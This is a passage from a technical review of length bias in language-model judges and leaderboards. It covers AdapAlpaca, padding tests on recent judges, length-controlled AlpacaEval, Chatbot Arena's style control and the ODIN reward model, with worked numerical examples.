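The copy-pasted answers are a much cleaner test because they have the same facts, tone and wording as the originals and differ only in length and repetition. As judges, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B preferred a single copy, while the smaller Llama3-8B often preferred three. Few users, if any, would want the same text three times, so this is a length bias by almost any standard. Hu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more prone to it.

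Length itself may still affect GPT-4's judgments despite this result. Length could raise an answer's score a little while the obvious repetition lowers it more. Testing this would require subtler padding.

Hu and colleagues also had 25 researchers and technology professionals compare the concise and detailed answers with the ordinary ones. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time with people and 16.0% with GPT-4, while the detailed answers won 61.6% and 65.8%. If GPT-4 had favoured length more than people did, it should have preferred the concise answers less often than they did, but it preferred them more often. Relative to these participants, GPT-4 shows no clear length bias on these answers, although it may still have disagreed with them on individual pairs.

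### Comparing answers of similar length

AlpacaEval normally compares every model's answers with one fixed set of GPT-4 answers, which average 364 words. A model can therefore improve its win rate by writing more. A regression can adjust the win rate afterwards, but Hu and colleagues instead change the reference answers in a version of the benchmark called AdapAlpaca.

AdapAlpaca uses five GPT-4 reference answers for each instruction, written to word limits of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. It compares a new model's answer with the reference for the same instruction in the same length band, so a 700-word answer is compared with a GPT-4 answer of 600 to 800 words.

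In one example from the paper, a model was asked whether a tweet calling someone an idiot is offensive, and it wrote around 600 words about context, language and potential harm. GPT-4 preferred this answer to AlpacaEval's fixed reference, but people did not, because such a simple question doesn't need 600 words. When AdapAlpaca replaced the fixed reference with another answer of around 600 words, GPT-4 and the human judges agreed.

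The new comparison avoids GPT-4's mistake without correcting it. People had preferred the short reference, which suited the simple question, but AdapAlpaca replaces it with a longer one. Both answers are now too long for the question, so nobody can favor either for being short.

Matching can change which model ranks higher. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model family, with and without direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO made the answers longer.

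| Model | Mean words | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 | 3.60% | 5.84% |
| 7B with DPO | 283 | 8.33% | 9.04% |
| 13B | 193 | 4.35% | 8.07% |
| 13B with DPO | 277 | 10.82% | 13.17% |
| 70B | 184 | 7.34% | 10.94% |
| 70B with DPO | 267 | 15.67% | 17.90% |

The smallest model with DPO ranks above the largest model without it on AlpacaEval but below it on AdapAlpaca; the rest of the ranking is the same. DPO still raises win rates at every model size on AdapAlpaca, but by less. For the 7B model, the gain falls from 4.73 points to 3.20. Gains in points are hard to compare across the two benchmarks because the models have higher win rates on AdapAlpaca before DPO. In log-odds, about half to two-thirds of each gain remains.

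The part that disappears isn't necessarily bias. DPO may have taught the models to include useful details that they had left out before, and a reference of similar length probably also includes such details.

### What matching on length takes away

GPT-4's own reference answers show how much AdapAlpaca disregards. Hu and colleagues compared each of the five sets with AlpacaEval's fixed reference answers.

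| Word limit | Mean words | Mean entropy per answer | Win rate against the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Suppose five developers each offer GPT-4 with one of these limits built in. The five systems would score between 20.7% and 71.2% on AlpacaEval. On AdapAlpaca, all five would score about 50%, because each would compete with answers that the same model wrote under the same limit. Anyone choosing between these systems would want to know that the first would answer the question about boiling an egg in at most 200 words and the last would use at least 800, but the AdapAlpaca scores would not show this difference.

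AdapAlpaca removes credit that a longer answer deserves when its extra words inform the user, and does the same to a shorter answer when the user wanted brevity. It also can't reward a model for adjusting its length to suit each question, because it compares each answer only with references of about the same length.

The human judgments suggest that some of the lost credit was deserved. Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. Human judges preferred GPT-4's answers with this prompt to its ordinary answers 66.7% of the time, but to the length-matched references only 58.9% of the time. Matching therefore removed nearly half of the prompt's 16.7-point advantage over an even split. Hu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4's win rates as a judge are closer to the human ones on AdapAlpaca, within about one point for the three prompts they tested.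 GPT-4 is therefore a better substitute for human judges on this comparison, but the comparison leaves out part of what people had valued.

The matching is also coarse. All three egg answers, with 7, 51 and 51 words, fall in the lowest band, where the references average 146 words. Concise answers won only 28.4% of the time on AdapAlpaca, perhaps because many of them were still compared with longer references. An answer that grows from 195 words to 205 moves to a band where the average reference is more than twice as long.

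The table above also raises a problem for the theory, because entropy rises from the fourth row to the fifth but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues explain that very long answers can become less consistent and therefore less desirable. This may well be true, but without a separate measure of desirability, the theory could explain a fall in the win rate as easily as a rise.

A judge can choose the wrong answer because it contains more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examines pairs in which the more informative answer is sometimes incorrect. This was true of 32% of the pairs in one dataset, where the model judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the proportion to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would show a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 68% to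 50%. Showing that a judge responds to information instead of length therefore does not show that it chooses the correct answer.

### Padding tests on recent judges

Recent judges seem to respond very little to length in ordinary answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 model judges it tested. It warns against generalizing, because the result depends on one scoring rubric and one way of measuring length differences. An average near zero could also occur if a judge rewards the information in longer answers and penalizes the padding, so that the two effects cancel out.

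Padding an answer without changing its content tests the second reaction directly. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with filler. The correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

A judge that picks the padded answer in 60% of pairs, the original in 20% and a tie in the rest would score +0.40.

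| Judge | Score on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's score amounts to six more verdicts for the original than for the padded version, which could be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, so these two judges favoured longer answers even when the extra words added nothing.

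Soumik also cut 25 answers short and asked the judges to compare them with the complete versions. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that Claude and GPT-4o reward added content and do not simply favour brevity. The result is less informative for Llama and Gemini, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also choose the complete answers.

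By late 2026 newer models had replaced all five. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five current judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) and two from 2024. They used 500 maths and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of biases in model judges. Each question has two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one of the two, following instructions to add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. For example, it expanded a 41-word explanation of why a pen costs $1 to 79 words. Its additions included "interestingly enough" and a sentence repeating the same subtraction.

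CALM originally padded only the worse answer. This can expose a judge that rewards padding, because it may switch to the worse answer. But a judge that penalizes padding becomes more likely to pick the better answer, so it looks perfectly robust despite its bias. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtract these random changes. Let CR be the share of verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated, and RR the share that stay the same after padding. The effect of padding is

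$$E = (1-\text{RR}) - (1-\text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

If padding changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 2%, the effect E is the difference, 10 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call the effect a bias when the lower end of its 95% interval is above five points.

All five 2026 judges had such a bias when the better answer was padded. They penalized the padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older of the two 2024 judges, rewarded it. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal between an old reward model and newer ones. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so the instruction alone cannot explain why old and new judges reacted in opposite ways. But newer models may follow it too strictly, and testing them without it would help show whether they do.

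The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Only three showed a bias when the better answer was padded, although five of the eight are fine-tuned language models. Two of those five were fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the judges that penalized padding.

Whether the current judges are wrong to penalize padding depends on what made the better answer better. Both answers are correct and complete, and the prompt that produced them lists concise language as part of clarity. Padding the better answer therefore removes some of the clarity that put it ahead, and a judge that switches to the other answer may be right that the padded one is no longer clearer. But the other answer can be worse in other ways, as in the pen question, where it ends "the pen's a dollar, dude."

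Asking people to judge the same padded pairs would show whether their verdicts switch too. But those verdicts would not settle what counts as an error, because the reviewers in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment gave padded reviews higher ratings. A model judge trained to agree with human verdicts might have to reward padding again.

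## Regression adjustment for length in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Leaderboards have to rank models on the answers the models wrote, and rewriting every answer to a common length would be expensive. Operators have mostly adjusted for length afterwards, using a regression on the judgments they already have. The two best-known adjustments are used by AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, and Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on them.

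### The question behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, which also runs on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first because they had found similar biases in the human data they analysed. They reconsidered once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard and models could rank higher by giving longer answers.

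Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answers, which in turn affects the judge's preference. The choice of model also affects that preference directly, through everything else about the answers. The ordinary win rate combines the two effects, while the adjusted win rate is meant to keep only the direct one, a controlled direct effect with the length difference set to zero.

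To estimate it, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b to instruction x, and σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage. In the instruction term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and the ψ values are how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is unusually good at coding is harder to beat on coding instructions.

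The length term divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Half a standard deviation becomes 0.46, one becomes 0.76 and three become 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. With this term, a model still scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 40% against another model, the other still scores 60% against it.

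Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. They then keep those difficulties and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model leaves the existing scores unchanged. For a leaderboard of 128 models, the regression has 1,189 parameters (three per model and one per instruction) estimated from 103,040 comparisons, but each model's length coefficient φ depends mainly on that model's own 805. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

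The last step is to delete the length term and average over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot E_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and the length coefficient is 0.8. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The three terms sum to 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

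| Length above the baseline, in standard deviations | Length term | Predicted win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 49% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 60% | 40% |

The model in this example beats the baseline only on instructions where its answer is much longer, so the regression ranks it below the baseline at equal length.

### What the adjustment changed in 2024

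Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that developers could not raise just by asking a model to write more. They prompted several models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible, and compared the results with ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise answers, before → after adjustment | Ordinary answers, before → after | Detailed answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
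| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost vanished. It narrowed much less for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (13.8 points to 12.2) and for Claude 2.1 (15.2 to 12.1). Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to a model's average win rate, fell from 25% to 10%. Part of that fall comes from higher average win rates. The remaining differences could be a length effect that the regression missed, or the more detailed answers could have been better.

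Models that wrote short responses gained the most from the adjustment. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, though a model may also write long responses for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard.

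In Chatbot Arena, people put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Adjusting AlpacaEval scores for length raised their rank correlation with these human judgments from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. The bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The models also differed greatly in ability, so any reasonable score would put most of them in roughly the right order.

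Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena's votes a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may respond to surface features, so the votes are not a neutral standard for length either. If Arena's voters favour long answers, perfect agreement with them would mean keeping some of the length effect. The higher correlation after length adjustment suggests that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than the voters did. It doesn't show that the right weight is zero, because a partial adjustment might have agreed with the voters even better.

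### Truncated answers and two simpler adjustments

A length adjustment can also be manipulated. Suppose a developer cuts most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lose and the intact ones win, so a regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

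To fix this, they add an extra penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what is left over. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. The attack would not have helped even without the penalty, since the GPT-4 models near the top of the leaderboard had adjusted scores of 30% to 50% with unaltered answers.

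The same problem can arise without any manipulation. A model that refuses some instructions in a single line produces short answers that lose. If the regression attributes some of those losses to length, the adjusted score removes part of the penalty for refusing.

Other people had proposed simpler adjustments. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. The length-normalized win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

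| Score | Points gained by truncation | Variation across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Balancing is easy to exploit because a tiny group of answers can count for half the score. Suppose a developer leaves 20 long answers intact, which win 90% of the time, and truncates the other 785, which win 1% of the time. The ordinary win rate is about 3%, but the balanced one is the average of 90% and 1%, or 45.5%. Normalizing resists truncation better than the regression and nearly matches it on the other two measures. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result still behaves like a win rate, whereas dividing by a function of length generally breaks the symmetry between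 two models.

### When the length term takes credit for content

The adjusted score estimates how the model would do against the baseline if their answers were equally long. Because no such answers are generated, the regression relies on instructions where the model wrote more or less than the baseline. The estimate is valid only if the model and instruction terms capture everything else that affects the judge's preference and varies with length.

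A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a judge ignores length completely. On half the instructions, a model's answers match the baseline's in length and content, and it wins 50% of the time. On the other half, it adds useful facts worth 0.6 in log-odds. Those answers are longer and win 65% of the time. The overall win rate is 57%. The regression can fit these results perfectly with a model term of zero and a length term of 0.6 on the second half, so the adjusted win rate is 50%. The model has lost its entire advantage, all of which came from better answers. (In practice the penalty on φ would leave it a little.)

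In this example, content affects both length and the judgment, but the regression has no measure of content. The instruction term helps only a little, because it is a single difficulty value for each instruction and does not describe the answers.

Human judgments suggest that the real adjustment also removes something people value. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people usually preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones and seldom preferred its concise ones. With similar prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted scores are much closer to an even split, at 51.6% for detailed answers and 41.9% for concise ones. The regression can't show whether those people shared the judge's bias or the adjustment removed much of a genuine preference.

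Dubois and colleagues want the score to be insensitive to such prompts because, they argue, an evaluation should put content before style, and users usually think of a leaderboard as rating models, not models combined with a particular prompt. This standard for a good benchmark differs from the standard for deciding whether a judgment is mistaken. Even if a judge were right to prefer the detailed answer every time, the benchmark would still be too easy to game by this standard.

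### Models that nearly always write more

The estimate at equal length is most reliable when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If they are longer on 95% of the instructions, the model gives the shorter answer in only about 40 of the 805 comparisons, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve.

In an extreme case, the data cannot separate the effect of length from the model term. If a model's answers are always 900 to 1,100 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 50, the scaled difference is between 18 and 22, and its tanh is practically 1 on every instruction. The length term then equals φ on every instruction and acts as a second model term, so the judgments determine only the sum of the two. A sum of 0.2 fits equally well with a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.6, which gives an adjusted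 win rate of 40%, or a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient of zero, which gives 55%. The extra penalty on φ favours the second solution, so the model could keep most of what it gained from length.

Adjusting across such a gap in length can also overcorrect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studies a training stage that made a model's answers about ten times shorter. An automated detector found a different rate of disclosures in the trained model's answers than in the original's, and the researchers wanted to know how much of this difference was due to length. When they ran a regression with the logarithm of length as a covariate, the difference changed sign. They concluded that they had over-adjusted, because length was itself a result of the training. They dropped the regression and assigned target lengths instead, which reproduced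 most of the difference. This shows that length alone can produce a difference of that size, but the researchers do not claim that the training caused the difference by changing length.

### How Chatbot Arena controls for style

Chatbot Arena's makers, then a research group called LMSYS and now a company called Arena, introduced an adjustment of their own in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the Bradley–Terry regression that already produced the ranking, in which each model has one strength coefficient β. It adds four features of the answers: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For answers A and B, the probability that A wins becomes

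$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad z_f=\text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\Big)$$

The fraction measures the difference relative to the total. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, it is 20/1,020, or 2%, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or 33%. The normalization puts all four features on a common scale. The ranking then uses only the β values, which in effect compares the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

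| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer on this relative scale, the regression predicts that the longer answer will win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The voters whose choices Dubois and colleagues used to validate their adjustment therefore favoured longer answers.

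The coefficient for lists is 0.111 without length in the regression and 0.031 with it, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. The coefficient for length might shrink in the same way if the regression included a measure of how much correct information each answer contained. For example, LMSYS notes that explaining the steps in an answer to a reasoning question may make the answer both longer and better. The post describes the analysis as observational and announces plans for randomized trials on length and formatting.

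The ranking moved considerably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. Many users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the post attributes this to style. The new ranking is consistent with that explanation, but the fact that it matches users' expectations isn't independent evidence that the adjustment is right.

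Unlike AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena estimates a single length coefficient for all models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the same method to votes from the French compar:IA website, points out that the regression estimates the style coefficients after accounting for stable differences between models. The adjustment therefore still applies to a model that always writes long answers, because the coefficient comes from variation in all models' answers. The drawback is that a model that uses extra length for worked examples loses as many points as one that uses the same extra length for repetition.

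### Tone, waiting time and position

Since 2024, Arena and others have added more features to this kind of regression. Some of these show more clearly than length does what we can and cannot infer from a coefficient.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and tone to the regression, with a language model rating each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers did well, but very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers think this is because some people had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone would remove the credit an answer earned for giving those people what they requested, just as adjusting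 for length would remove the credit a long answer earned from someone who asked for a thorough explanation.

Scale AI, a data company, runs a leaderboard based on comparisons inside its own chat application. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

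Scale AI also controls for loading time, and found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, even though hardly anyone enjoys waiting. The report suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression omits a variable correlated with slow answers. For example, models that reason before answering are slower and may answer some questions better. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking dropped from second place to seventh. If the thinking improved its answers, the adjustment partly penalized it for quality. The length coefficient could also partly reflect quality, although this is less obvious because people may like length for its own sake.

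The effect of screen position is much easier to interpret than that of length. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new kind of comparison, which appears in the middle of an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the model on the left, as well as models from the same organization as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression. Being on the left cannot make an answer better, so any advantage it brings is an error by nearly any standard. Continuing a conversation begun by a model from the same organization might make an answer more coherent, and the regression cannot distinguish that from mere familiarity. The effect of length is even more ambiguous, but all of these terms enter the regression in the same way.

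### Present practice on human-vote leaderboards

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it, so readers can see how much each model's rank depends on the adjustment. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyzes votes up to July 2025, describes the adjustment's coefficients as fairly stable over time.

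In August 2025 Arena made an exception for models that search the web, making the unadjusted ranking their default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat and the company wanted to study those effects first. Search votes have the largest length coefficient of the four leaderboards that *SciArena* (2025) compares: 0.33, against 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Chatbot Arena's vision leaderboard and 0.141 for SciArena itself, where researchers vote on answers based on scientific literature. People searching the web may want long answers with many sources.

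*SciArena* interprets its low length coefficient as a sign of reduced length bias and more reliable votes, but the coefficient alone doesn't show this. Its operators reformat all answers into a standard style, which may leave less variation in length. For example, if judges add 0.01 in log-odds for each percentage point of relative length, the standardized coefficient is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 25 points and 0.14 when it is 14 points, even though the judges respond to length in the same way. *What Wins a Vote?* more cautiously describes its coefficients as remaining associations with the vote.

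Others have adapted the regression to their own users. *RSI Arena* uses the four original features and reports the ratings with and without them. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' votes on medical answers, adds a feature for whether an answer contains citations, to separate superficial attributes from the quality of the information. But clinicians can use citations to check the information, and a longer answer may cover a rare diagnosis. Classing citations and length as presentation assumes that clinicians have no good reason to value them.

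### Model-judged benchmarks since 2024

Style control also spread to benchmarks that use a model as the judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and used style control to estimate what the judge's preferences would be if every model had the same style. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the length feature built into the second version of Arena-Hard to check a method for limiting length during reinforcement learning. The paper correctly notes that the adjustment changes only how the judge's decisions are combined, not the answers or the decisions themselves. It also compared the policies directly and repeated the evaluation with a different judge, which gives its conclusion more support than the adjusted score alone could.

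Length-controlled AlpacaEval is still used, mostly to compare training methods, and researchers often treat the adjusted score as free of length bias. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the formula to translations and reports that the formula removes length bias and needs about 400 items per comparison. The paper's adjusted and unadjusted win rates agree within one or two points, perhaps because the source text largely determines a translation's length and leaves little to adjust. Where lengths do differ, one translation may have left out a sentence, and the adjustment could then reduce the penalty for the omission.

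The gap between the adjusted and ordinary win rates is also easy to misread. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a variant of direct preference optimization with the original at 16 combinations of settings. The variant had the higher adjusted win rate in 13 combinations but the higher ordinary win rate in only nine. In 14, its adjusted win rate exceeded its ordinary one by a larger margin than the original's did, which the paper takes as evidence that the variant exploits length less. But the margin grows whenever a model writes less than the baseline and the judge favours length. The June 2023 GPT-4 had a margin of 14.4 points in the original leaderboard for that reason. Since the variant wrote shorter answers in 12 of the 16 combinations, its larger margin may reflect little more than their length.

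*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on AlpacaEval because the length adjustment penalized it for writing about 200 characters more than a model trained with a simple rule based on model size. This is possible, but the adjustment removes only the part of a model's success that varies with length, and does not apply a fixed penalty per character. If the adjustment is to blame, the model should do much better on the unadjusted win rate, and the difference should come from instructions on which it wrote more than usual.

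The direction of the adjustment depends on the judge. Dubois and colleagues designed it when model judges favoured long answers, but the current judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding, so φ can be negative with such judges. Suppose φ is −0.3 and a model as good as the baseline pads its answers until they are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then −0.23, and the model wins 44% of the time. Setting that term to zero removes the penalty for padding and restores the win rate to 50%.

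## Reward models made uncorrelated with length

A leaderboard can adjust for length after judging is finished, but a policy in training learns from individual scores, so those scores have to be corrected before the policy learns from them. Balancing the training data by length and subtracting a fixed penalty per word have had mixed results. Several groups have instead tried to build reward models whose scores have no statistical relation to length, or to remove that relation from reward models that are already trained.

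### A separate head for length

In an early attempt in 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a large reward model jointly with a much smaller one, fitted the product of their outputs to the preference labels, and used only the large one to train the policy. The small model had a higher learning rate and noisy input, which obscured an answer's meaning but not its length. They hoped the small model would absorb the effect of length, but this only partly worked. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for a reward model based on LLaMA and from 0.39 to 0.30 for one based on BLOOMZ. The training objective had no term for length, so the small model could also have learned other simple patterns.

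Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put length into the objective. An ordinary reward model has one final layer, called a head, that computes the score from the hidden state. ODIN has two heads on the same hidden state, one for a quality score r^Q and one for a length score r^L. Training fits the sum of the two to the labels, with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

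$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)-r^Q(y_l)-r^L(y_l)\big)$$

This formula does not determine how the two heads divide the score between them. A second term does that:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here L is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The researchers compute it over a batch of answers to many prompts. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term pushes the two heads to use different directions in the hidden state:

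$$\mathcal{L}_O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

W_Q and W_L are the heads' weights, and the term is zero when they are at right angles. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also satisfy both new terms, so the researchers normalize the weights to rule this out. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(y_w)+\mathcal{L}_L(y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\mathcal{L}_O$$

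with both constants λ set to 1.

After this, the researchers drop the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. Suppose the quality head gives the short and padded egg answers 1.0 each, while the length head gives the short one 0.1 and the padded one 0.5. The sum favours the padded answer by 0.4, which may help the reward model fit the judges' choices. On the quality score alone, the two answers tie, so the policy gains nothing by padding.

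The informative egg answer is as long as the padded one, so it would also lose the 0.4 from the length head. It would still beat the short answer if the quality head scored it higher for its extra facts. But the second term limits how much the quality head can raise scores for extra facts across the dataset, because answers with more facts are usually longer.

### ODIN against a length penalty

The researchers trained reward models on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. On the test data, the rank correlation between length and score (Kendall's τ) was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality head. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs.

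A simpler alternative is a fixed length penalty α per token. The right α depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy's answers change. A constant penalty also removes only a linear relation. ODIN's loss measures only linear correlation too, but the rank correlations also disappeared.

To compare the methods, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers. GPT-4 scored each policy by comparing its answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts. At a given length, the better method is the one whose best policy scores higher. Comparing policies at the same length reduces the risk that GPT-4's preference for long answers decides the result.

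The penalty improved on the ordinary reward model, but ODIN did better. ODIN's best policies scored higher wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens, slightly below the starting model's 220, even though the competing policies used both length penalties and reward clipping, which caps very high rewards, and had a larger search for good settings.

Eight college students also compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies trained using a length penalty, at three matched average lengths between about 220 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, and the margin grew with length. The study was small, with only 60 prompts at each length, but a preference for longer or shorter answers would not easily explain the result. It supports *ODIN*'s claim that the quality head is a better training signal at a given length. It does not show whether a different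 length would have served users better.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

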